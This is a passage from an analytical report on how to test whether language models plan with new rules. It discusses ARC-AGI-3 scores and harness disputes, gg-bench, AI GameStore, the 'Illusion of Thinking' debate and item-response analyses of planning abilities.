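The random domains of Reasoning Core come closest to such a test. When Sileo and colleagues introduced the generator in 2025, they tested GPT-5 on 200 planning instances at an easy setting and 200 at a hard one. The generator samples a new domain for every instance, so the model faced about 200 different sets of rules at each setting. That is far more than in any of the studies above, and enough to support a claim about the kind of domain the generator produces.

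The published result is of little use for judging whether GPT-5 can plan. The planning scores appear only as two bars in a chart of many tasks, without numbers. Sileo and colleagues report that all the tasks were challenging for GPT-5 and that the hard setting led to more failures on most of them, but they don't discuss planning separately. They also ran the model with low reasoning effort, which may have affected planning in particular, since Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a lot of reasoning when names were meaningless.

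Even an exact score would be hard to interpret, because some instances may be as trivial as the printed example, and GPT-5 wasn't tested on familiar domains of the same difficulty.

Debnath and colleagues wrote three domains from scratch, about rescuing victims, stacking with a robot arm and managing library books. They used the domains only to compare ways of estimating difficulty, and they report no planning scores for language models on them. Such scores could have provided a small test of planning with new rules, although the domains' themes are familiar.

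Liu's 56 text worlds with invented rules offer some indirect evidence that a language model can use newly stated rules to reach a goal. Liu kept only worlds that a model usually won with a summary of the rules and usually lost without one. The model's losses without the summary make it unlikely that it already knew how to win.

This is encouraging, but Liu designed the check to select worlds, not to measure the model, and the selection favours worlds the model could solve. Liu also reworded some summaries to pass the check, and the rewording might suggest a strategy as well as explain the rules. An independent test would fix the rules and their wording in advance, then report the results for every world, including those where the model failed.

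## Results when the rules must be discovered

Language models improved quickly at games with hidden rules during 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September, and a second test setup gave 99.9%. People disagree about how much of the 99.9% is due to the model and how much to its harness, the software that shows the model each screen, manages its memory and passes on its actions. The low scores from earlier in the year may be weak evidence about planning, because a model that never works out the rules cannot plan with them.

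### ARC-AGI-3 scores from March to September 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games. These are the main results with what it now calls the Standard harness, which is meant to treat every company's models alike:

| Reported | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.43% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.18% |
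| About June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% |

The March score reflects ARC Prize's April scoring changes. *ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for the three other models on the leaderboard at release: 0.40% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for xAI's Grok-4.20.

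The scores are not perfectly comparable over time. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reworded its prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes from turn to turn. It didn't retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000, so their scores may be lower than they would have been with the new prompt. The effect was probably small, because Opus 4.8 apparently had the new prompt and still scored only 1.5%.

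The models also ran at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says that Opus 5 was tested only at "high" because the testing window was short. Astra's 62.7% comes from its "max" setting, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 54.8% at "high". Neither complication comes close to explaining the rise since March.

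Astra could have scored 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people needed, or by leaving some levels unfinished. The second seems more likely, because ARC Prize observes that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics. Unfinished games were also common in July. After Opus 5's run, models had solved only six of the 25 public games, according to the technology site The Decoder.

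### How GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from the public games. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, coding agents compared the models' reasoning with that strategy, and a person checked the findings. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in ordinary runs, so ARC Prize used a separate run designed to elicit explanations. The model may have reasoned differently when it earned its official score.

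In the most common kind of failure, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out its role in the game. Models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. And when they won a level, they often learned the wrong lesson from it. Each of these patterns could involve a mistake about the rules, the goal or the plan, so it helps to sort the individual cases:

| Game and model | What the model got right | What went wrong | Likely failure |
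|---|---|---|---|
| cd82, Opus 4.7 | One action rotates a container and another pours or dips paint | It never used the two together to reproduce a target picture | Goal finding or planning |
| cn04, Opus 4.7 | A shape has to be rotated and then placed | It tried to make whole shapes overlap and misread changes in the top row as progress | Goal finding |
| ls20, GPT-5.5 | Nothing reported | It took a game about key combinations for Breakout | Modelling the rules |
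| ka59, Opus 4.7 | There are two characters and two targets | It thought that a click teleported the active character | Modelling the rules |
| ar25, Opus 4.7 | Movement is mirrored, and the axis can move | It later invented rules about punching holes and flipping | Keeping a correct model |
| ar25, GPT-5.5 | Movement is mirrored | It kept returning to other theories, such as Pong and Tower of Hanoi | Committing to a correct model |

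None of these is a clear case of a bad plan based on a correct model of the game. Opus 4.7 on cd82 comes closest. By its sixth action it had seen what both relevant actions did, and combining them, by turning the container and then dipping it, would have taken what Papineau calls means-end reasoning. But Opus may not have realised that it was supposed to reproduce the picture, in which case it had no goal to plan for. ARC Prize has already worked out the rules and goal of each public game for its analysis, so it could apply Liu's check here by giving them to the model.

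A model can also complete a level while misunderstanding the rules, so counting completed levels can overstate what it has learned. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions with a mistaken idea of what a click did. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but it kept clicking targets to fill them and never recovered.

The confusion with familiar games looks like template recall, except that the model retrieves a set of rules instead of a plan. GPT-5.5 named the games it was drawing on. The models went wrong by continuing to act on the comparison after it stopped fitting what they saw. Comparing an unfamiliar game to a known one is a reasonable first guess when there are no instructions, and human players probably make similar guesses.

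### Lost memory as an explanation

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders propose a different cause for some of these failures. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn, although it could still see its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

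A screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so the window holds at most 42 screens, even at one character per cell. Opus 4.7 took 227 actions to discover the movable axis in ar25. If its run had the same limit, most of its earlier actions had already dropped out of the window by then, and the evidence for the discovery would have dropped out about 40 actions later. Opus 4.7 may therefore have drifted into invented rules partly because the harness removed its record of what it had tried.

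OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two of its own settings switched on. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private thinking from one action to the next, and compaction summarises old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

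This is good evidence that lost memory lowered the model's score, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher one. The two settings control what the model remembers and include no advice about the games. Even with them, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for an average human tester, so much of its difficulty remains unexplained.

### The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses

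ARC Prize tested Astra with two setups in September. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features built by the model's developer. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes these features as keeping the reasoning state and compacting longer conversations, the same two changes OpenAI had made in July.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
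|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. With the effort setting held constant, the adapter raised the score by 36 points at "max" and 45 points at "high".

Comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol have caused more confusion. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the older model's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so about 55 points of the gain come from the model itself, including whatever it learned in training.

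Critics attribute most of the rest to the harness. TNW notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that the adapter is proprietary and that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimization. ARC Prize's description mentions only memory features, so it gives little support to the second complaint, at least for this test.

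Those features contain no rules, goals or search procedures for any game, so the planning seems to come from Astra. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, and an outsider can't rule out that something else happens on OpenAI's servers. The same uncertainty applies to the Standard harness, where ARC Prize gives models no tools but acknowledges that they could be using their own behind the interface.

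With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" and 17.5% with it set to low, possibly because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort some of that thinking moves into private text, which the harness discards. The adapter keeps both, and scores with it hardly vary with effort. This pattern also fits the memory explanation, although each score may come from a single run. If "none" means no private reasoning at all, the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% with the adapter must come mostly from how it handles the conversation, since there was no reasoning to retain.

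ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness allows fair comparisons between companies and that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it. For a test of planning, the Provider Adapter score seems more informative, though deciding what to write down is also a useful ability. Human testers remembered their reasoning from one key press to the next, and they still had to do the planning themselves.

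Even the fairness of the Standard harness is disputed. According to The Decoder, the argument in July was about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 is partly due to the interface.

### How Astra played

The strongest evidence that Astra planned is how few actions it needed. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline comes from people's first attempts, so it includes the actions they took to explore. A system that tried actions until something worked could not finish in so few. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they won.

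Astra's notes also suggest that it planned with rules it had discovered. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two mechanisms, which it identified by colour number. Another note listed the coordinates of the control for each operation. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had also translated games into algebra, including equations for reflections.

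A plan recalled whole from another game would be unlikely to mention these particular controls and mechanisms. The plan's structure could still be familiar, though, and Astra may have trained on similar games. ARC Prize chose the examples, so they show what Astra's notes can look like but not how often the notes guided its play.

### Harnesses with code and tools

Some harnesses do much more than preserve memory. Before the release, the ARC Prize Foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model run Python code to retrieve and process information from its past actions. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of the game TR87, but the score stayed at 0.0% in another game, BP35.

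TR87 is convincing evidence for the foundation's conclusion that Opus 4.6 could read the screens and use the controls. The foundation also concludes that specially built harnesses are a poor measure of general progress, because their gains don't carry over to new games. The harness didn't help in BP35, for example, but the result doesn't show why. Perhaps the model needed better memory in TR87, while BP35 depended on a rule it never discovered. Or perhaps the Python code in TR87 did some of the planning, since a short program can try thousands of action sequences. A tester could distinguish these explanations by giving the model its full history but no way to run code.

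ARC Prize observed Astra writing such programs itself in a harness called PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze-like game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs to handle combat, track moving patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. Astra worked out the rules and wrote the search program, which the computer then ran. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had no code interpreter.

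This way of playing makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. If the program's predictions are wrong, the model has inferred the wrong rules. If the predictions are right but the program can't find a winning sequence, either the search is at fault or the model has the wrong goal.

Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's own harness, compared with the official 30.16%. The two figures are not comparable because, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, outside results on ARC-AGI-3 are self-reported and come from public games, which are easier and which harness builders can study in advance. The claim still suggests that a harness can matter as much for Anthropic's models as for OpenAI's.

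### Scores on gg-bench and AI GameStore

The two-player games of gg-bench need no exploration, because the model receives the rulebook and a list of legal moves. Verma and colleagues had each model play 30 matches of each of the 126 games against a trained agent. The models date from 2024 and early 2025:

| Model | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.9% |
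| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5% |
| o3-mini | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.5% |
| o1 | 36.3% |

The last three are reasoning models, and they won more than three times as often as the others. Since every model had the same rules, the gap probably reflects how well each model used them. Verma and colleagues also found that GPT-4o lost most of its matches because the opponent outplayed it, and only a few because it made illegal moves. They attribute the losses mainly to weak strategy over several turns and to trouble applying the written rules to new situations.

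It is hard to judge the models' absolute ability from the win rates, because the opponent has practised the game extensively. A person who had just read the rulebook might also lose most matches. Stronger versions of the trained agents beat these opponents 91% of the time, so a better strategy exists, but those versions had also practised. The model with the best score, o1, also wrote the games, although its lead over DeepSeek-R1 is within the margin of error.

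AI GameStore compares models with people on 100 adapted games. Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven models released in 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people to play.

The 8.5% figure is a geometric mean, which gives a lot of weight to very low scores. In 30–40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median, and the researchers counted each such score as 1%. If that happened in 35% of the games, the models averaged about 27% of the human median in the rest. A model that matched the human median in all the other games would still average only 20%. The result therefore depends on how many games the models scored below 1% in, as well as how badly they played the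 others.

Models did worst in games that human raters judged demanding in memory, planning or learning how the world works. This doesn't separate the effects of the three abilities, because a game that requires one may also require the others. Ying and colleagues raise timing as another possible cause. The game paused every second for the model to choose its actions for the next second, whereas people could react to every frame. The model also received a description of the game, a scratchpad for notes and recent screenshots, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean it failed to discover the rules from scratch.

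### Which results bear on planning

Failures fall in different places in these tests, mainly because the models start with different information:

| Result | What the model has to find out | Where failures fall | Evidence about planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| gg-bench | Nothing, apart from how to win | Strategy and applying the rulebook | Fairly direct, but only for older models |
| AI GameStore | Details missing from the description | Memory, planning and learning the rules, possibly also timing | Mixed with other causes |
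| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | The rules and the goal | Mostly modelling and goal finding | Little |
| ARC-AGI-3, Astra with the adapter | The rules and the goal | Very few failures | Success requires planning |

The ARC-AGI-3 models that failed in May probably had more trouble interpreting the effects of their actions than discovering them. Opus 4.7 often saw the important effects within a few actions, as in the game cd82, but misinterpreted them. The harness may have made this worse by discarding the model's reasoning.

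A model can't reliably finish the ARC-AGI-3 games in few actions unless it can explore, model the game, find the goal and plan. A high score, such as Astra's, is therefore evidence of planning. A low score is harder to interpret because a weakness in any of these abilities could cause it, so the failures of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are hardly evidence that they can't plan. AutumnBench is better suited to explaining failures because it tests prediction and planning separately.

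The plans Astra needed were also fairly short. People who solved an ARC-AGI-3 game typically took about eight minutes. In the public game vc33, the first level needs fewer than five actions and the sixth about 50. By comparison, the longest plans in Corrêa and colleagues' stated-rules tests had more than a thousand steps. ARC-AGI-3 games are also deterministic, so a plan that is correct when the model makes it stays correct while it is carried out. Astra's score does not show how it would plan in a world where the same action can have different results, as in some of AutumnBench's worlds.

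## Deciding what a pass or a failure shows

A system can solve problems in a new world without working out its plans from the rules, and it can fail there even though it can plan. Most explanations for either result predict something a tester can check. It is best to choose the checks before seeing the score, because a tester who likes the result will be tempted to stop checking.

### Other explanations for a pass

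If the instances are new and the validator accepts the plans, the system can't simply have repeated stored answers. It may still have succeeded in one of these ways:

| Explanation | Check | Result that counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The plans have a familiar structure under new names | Set one-rule twins | The system solves both members of most pairs |
| Training covered the generator's whole range | Compare scores on a published generator and a private one with different mechanics, at equal difficulty | The scores are about equal |
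| Trial and error found the solutions | Give a random player and a systematic explorer the same allowances | They rarely win, or need far more actions |
| A planning program did the work | Remove the tools, or read the log of what the system ran | The score holds up without tools |

If a system solves two worlds that differ by one rule, and no single plan works in both, that is evidence against the explanation that it reused a plan from a familiar structure. A critic could object that the system has stored both plans and uses whichever one fits. The tester can weaken this objection by changing the same domain in ten different ways, each of which needs its own plan.

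The hardest explanation to rule out is that the model's training covered similar worlds, because equal scores on two generators are evidence against it only if the generators really build their worlds differently.

The risk that a system passes by trial and error grows with the number of attempts the tester allows. A system with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. When the rules are stated, allowing one attempt per instance avoids the problem. If the rules are hidden, the number of actions the system takes matters more than whether it wins.

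### Planners that the system writes itself

Removing a system's tools shows whether it depends on a planning program, but doesn't settle how to describe a system that wrote the program itself. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to find routes in one ARC-AGI-3 game, and people can reasonably disagree about whether Astra inferred those routes.

The argument for saying so is that the model and its program together meet Papineau's definition of means-end reasoning, because they combine separate facts about what actions do and use the result to choose what to do. If a precondition changes, the model rewrites a line of the program and the plan changes too. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a strategy must lack generality if it differs from the human one. They think competence depends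 on how general and flexible a computation is. A machine that adds by a general method can be competent at addition even if humans don't use that method, unlike a machine that looks up stored sums. On this view, it hardly matters that the model used a Python program to run the search.

A model that passes by writing a breadth-first search program has arguably not planned, because it can recall the short textbook program whole and the computer then combines the actions into a plan. Someone who types a domain into the planning program Fast Downward has not planned the route, just as someone who uses a calculator has not done the long division.

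Millière and Rathkopf's paper also contains a criterion that helps the critics, in its discussion of a dispute about letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. Language models did badly on these puzzles, and their defenders argued that the puzzles required counting positions, which the models could not do reliably without a Python interpreter. It seems fair to let a model use a program for counting, because counting is a separate skill from seeing an analogy. This reasoning does not extend as easily to a program that searches for a sequence of actions, because that search is not separate from planning in the same way.

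Writing a program that correctly solves a planning problem is still an achievement. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, write Python programs to explore the states of planning problems. On questions about which facts could ever become true, the model scored 35.4% with programs and 56.9% when it reasoned in words. Most of the failures came from programs that encoded the problem wrongly or explored the wrong states. Across all question types, the programs listed the states correctly on 325 of 1,040 questions, and the final answer was correct on all 325.

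When a model solves a world by writing a search program, the fairest description is that the model worked out the rules and the program did the search. The two together should be credited with means-end inference, and the model alone only if it can also plan without running code. A model that reasons in words, by contrast, has to apply the rules itself at every step. Very large worlds are a middle case. Blind search fails there, so the model has to give the program useful subgoals or a good estimate of the distance to the goal, which requires understanding how actions in that world lead to goals. A tester should report scores with and without code, and keep the programs.

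### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished what a creature knows (its competence) from what it does when tested (its performance). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. Dropping toys may show only that their motor control is poor.

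Some failures do reflect a missing ability. Chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone gives a similar example from machine vision. Nine image-recognition networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Neither image resolution nor the available answers could explain the failure.

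Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fair: give machines the limits that people have, give people the limits that machines have, or adapt the task to each. In the dispute over harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, for example, a tester could clear people's memory as far as possible by having a different person make each move, using the previous player's notes.

Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers usually apply the distinction to language models in only one direction, doubting successes but taking failures at face value. The two philosophers describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide an ability: extra demands in the task, too little computation when the model answers, and interference from another process inside the model. In their example of interference, small networks trained to do clock arithmetic had formed a general method, but memorised answers still spoiled their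 results on new sums until later in training.

A model that fails a one-rule twin of Blocksworld might still have a general planning procedure. The familiar names might interfere by triggering the usual Blocksworld plan. The failure would then show that the model retrieved a plan this time, not that it is unable to plan any other way. If the model solves the same twin once random strings replace the names, interference is the likely cause.

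These are the main obstacles to check after a failure:

| Possible obstacle | Check |
|---|---|
| The instance has no solution, or the scorer is faulty | Solve the instance with a planner and submit its plan |
| The system misperceived the state | Ask it to list the objects and facts before it plans |
| It didn't know the rules or the goal | State both, and ask what single actions would do |
| It couldn't produce the required format | Accept a simpler format and count malformed answers separately |
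| It ran out of space or stopped early | Compare the length of a full answer with the limit, and separate unfinished plans from illegal ones |
| It lost track of the state | Report the current facts after every action |
| A familiar plan interfered | Replace the names |

Without such checks, a model's defender can use the distinction to excuse any failure by proposing another obstacle, much as a critic can dismiss any animal's success by proposing another simple rule. The defender should have to name the obstacle, and the tester should then remove it and repeat the test. If the score doesn't improve, that obstacle was not the main cause of the failure.

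A tester who removes an obstacle from a task must also avoid removing the planning. When Huang and colleagues asked models to name an action that could never become legal, the models averaged 2.9%. They averaged about 66% when given four options, but checking four actions is much easier than finding one, and guessing alone would score 25%. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the original answer format had kept the models from showing an ability they already had.

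A tester with access to a model's internal probabilities can use a less demanding test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of reasoning about other people's beliefs, in which a model that can't answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to a wrong one. For planning, the tester could compare the probabilities the model assigns to a useful next action and a useless one.

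### How people play without familiar cues

People also do much worse when a world loses its familiar cues. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, takes a key and reaches a door. They then changed how things looked. The rules and the shortest route stayed the same, except that one version had ladders that needed an unusual sequence of key presses. A different group of 120 people played each version, with no information about the goal:

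| Version | Minutes | Deaths | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need unusual key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks replace objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As with the textured empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
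| Plain blocks hide among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues are missing | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

The 20-minute average is probably too low an estimate for people in general. Many players gave up on that version, even though the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and nobody could play for more than 30 minutes. Many of those who finished said they could do so only by memorising the game.

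To check whether the altered versions were just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent with no prior knowledge of keys or ladders on a smaller game with similar changes. Hiding what objects were, where they were, or what the player could stand on made no significant difference to the agent. But it needed nearly twice as many interactions when similar things no longer looked alike, so the control is less convincing for that version.

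In the original game, nearly all players reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so in a version that showed both as plain blocks. The change removed the information that told players what to plan for, but it did not make them worse at planning. A model's lower score in a stripped-down world may have the same cause, so the tester needs human scores from that version, not from the original.

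Familiar cues can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people headed straight for a princess and missed the hidden rewards. A player that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A dispute in 2025 involved output limits, impossible instances and a mismatch between instructions and scoring. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles at increasing sizes, with 25 attempts per model at each size. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although most were well below their output limits. The researchers concluded that the models lacked generalisable problem-solving skills and might face fundamental barriers.

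One of the puzzles was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models had run into limits on the length of their answers. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the lists would have these lengths:

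| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The limit was 64,000 tokens, so no model could have listed the moves for 13 disks. But most models failed by eight disks, where a full list takes up 4% of the limit. Lawsen's first version assumed that models wrote out the whole list again at every step, which would have exhausted the limit at six or seven disks. Readers objected that models don't do this, and the corrected estimate no longer matches the number of disks at which models failed.

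Lawsen then suggested that the models chose to stop early, and cited a replication in which a model wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer short. This may explain some failures. A model that stops early leaves a correct but unfinished list, while a confused model makes an illegal move, so counting each kind of failure would have settled much of the argument. A constant error rate per move is not enough to explain the collapse. At that constant rate, a model that solves five disks 95% of the time should still solve eight disks 66% of the time.

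Lawsen also asked four models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did very well, although Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics. Their success shows that the length of the answer mattered, but it is weak evidence of planning, because the recursive solution is a standard programming exercise that a model can easily recall.

Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi and asked them only to carry it out. Accuracy didn't improve. They considered this a further sign of weak reasoning, but it also suggests that the models failed at keeping track of the steps, since they no longer had to find a method. Long Tower of Hanoi problems are therefore a poor test of whether a model can find a plan.

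Lawsen's criticism of River Crossing is much stronger. In this puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The tests included versions with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which are impossible to solve. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later re-examination of the two puzzles, makes the same criticism. Six pairs and a boat can be arranged on the two banks in at most 2¹³ = 8,192 ways, so a program could have found the mistake almost instantly.

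The impossible instances don't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings, and went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare online, which would fit a model that retrieves solutions it has seen. Lawsen argues that Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but hardly any choice between them, so its length exaggerates its difficulty. Either explanation could be right, because the two puzzles differ in both familiarity and the amount of search they require.

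Lawsen found another mismatch in the block-stacking puzzle. The prompt asked for the fewest moves, but the scorer accepted any valid solution, so a model that followed the instructions would have attempted a harder problem than the one the researchers scored.

The study shows that reasoning models from early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact sequences and at some short puzzles. It doesn't establish a fundamental barrier, and GPT-5 has since produced a valid but repetitive plan of 1,729 steps.

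### Judging single actions and judging what is reachable

Even after all these checks, a failure may not be a failure of planning as a whole. Huang and colleagues looked for separate abilities in the results of ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about 13 PDDL domains. Some questions concern a single step, such as which actions are legal now or what an action would change. Others concern everything that could happen later: whether a fact can ever become true, whether an action can ever become legal, or which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan.

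The researchers tested models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, which answered directly, after written reasoning, or with files for notes. They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. With one ability θ and difficulty *b*, the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − *b*), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Their preferred version has two abilities and multiplies the results:

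*P*(correct) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂).

Strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the two factors are 0.95 and 0.10, the model answers correctly only 9.5% of the time. The researchers compared this with versions in which the abilities can offset each other:

| Version | AIC | BIC | Held-out error | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 21,244.7 | 21,459.5 | 0.3571 | 84.7% |
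| Two abilities that can offset each other | 23,032.8 | 23,462.3 | 0.3528 | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, both necessary | 20,978.2 | 21,407.8 | 0.3249 | 86.1% |
| Four abilities, all necessary | 24,773.3 | 25,632.4 | 0.3194 | 86.3% |

Lower is better in the first three columns. AIC and BIC measure how well a version fits the data, with a penalty for each parameter. The held-out error measures how well a version predicts answers the researchers set aside.

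The BIC values seem to rest on a questionable sample size. By the usual formulas, BIC exceeds AIC by *k*(ln *n* − 2), where *k* is the number of parameters and *n* the sample size. The one-ability version has 1,089 parameters and a gap of 214.8, which gives *n* = 9. That matches the number of models in the original analysis, but each model took the test under three conditions, so there were 27 test-takers and 28,080 answers. Even with *n* = 27, BIC would favour a single ability by more than 1,100 points. AIC and the held-out error still favour two necessary abilities over one. The held-out error is the better guide because it doesn't depend on counting parameters, and it shows only a modest advantage for two.

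Larger models were much better at judging single actions, but hardly better at judging what is reachable. Written reasoning also helped only with judging single actions.

Huang and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of reachable facts. Its accuracy on questions about whether a fact could become true rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a misleading list lowered accuracy by about 23 points. They conclude that the model can read such a list but can't produce one. That explanation fits these questions well, but complete lists helped little with the other two kinds. Accuracy on naming an action that can never become legal rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%. Naming an action that is missing from a list should be easy, so something else must be causing those failures.

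If the two abilities are real, a test that measures only one is a poor guide to how well a model plans. The small Qwen model in the fine-tuning study may have only one of them, since it mostly obeyed the rules of unfamiliar domains but wandered without reaching the goal. Testers can add a few questions on each ability to a planning test to see which one a model lacks.

The study is weaker evidence about transfer. It compares kinds of question rather than familiar and unfamiliar rules, so it doesn't show whether either ability carries over to new domains. None of the questions requires a complete plan. The largest models tested had 27 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, might behave differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 231 valid plans on tasks without meaningful names, which suggests that the weakness is at least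 less severe in such models, because reaching a distant goal is hard without some idea of what is reachable.

### How far a pass should change a tester's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these judgements. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a system infers its plans from the rules and that it retrieves them by recognising familiar structures. The tester can give the system an obfuscated domain or a set of one-rule twins, and a pass on the twins means solving both members of most pairs. The probabilities of a pass below are invented for illustration:

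| Test | If the system infers | If it retrieves | Ratio | Belief in inference after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated domain | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 62% |
| One-rule twins | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | 93% |

For the obfuscated domain, the calculation is

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.62.

The retrieving system can still reuse its plans after renaming, but not across twins. The twins are slightly harder for the system that infers, but this has little effect on the strength of the evidence. A pass is strong evidence of inference when a retrieving system would be unlikely to pass, whether or not the test is difficult. A sceptic who starts with a 10% probability that the system infers would move to 15% after a pass on the obfuscated domain and to 61% after a pass on the twins.

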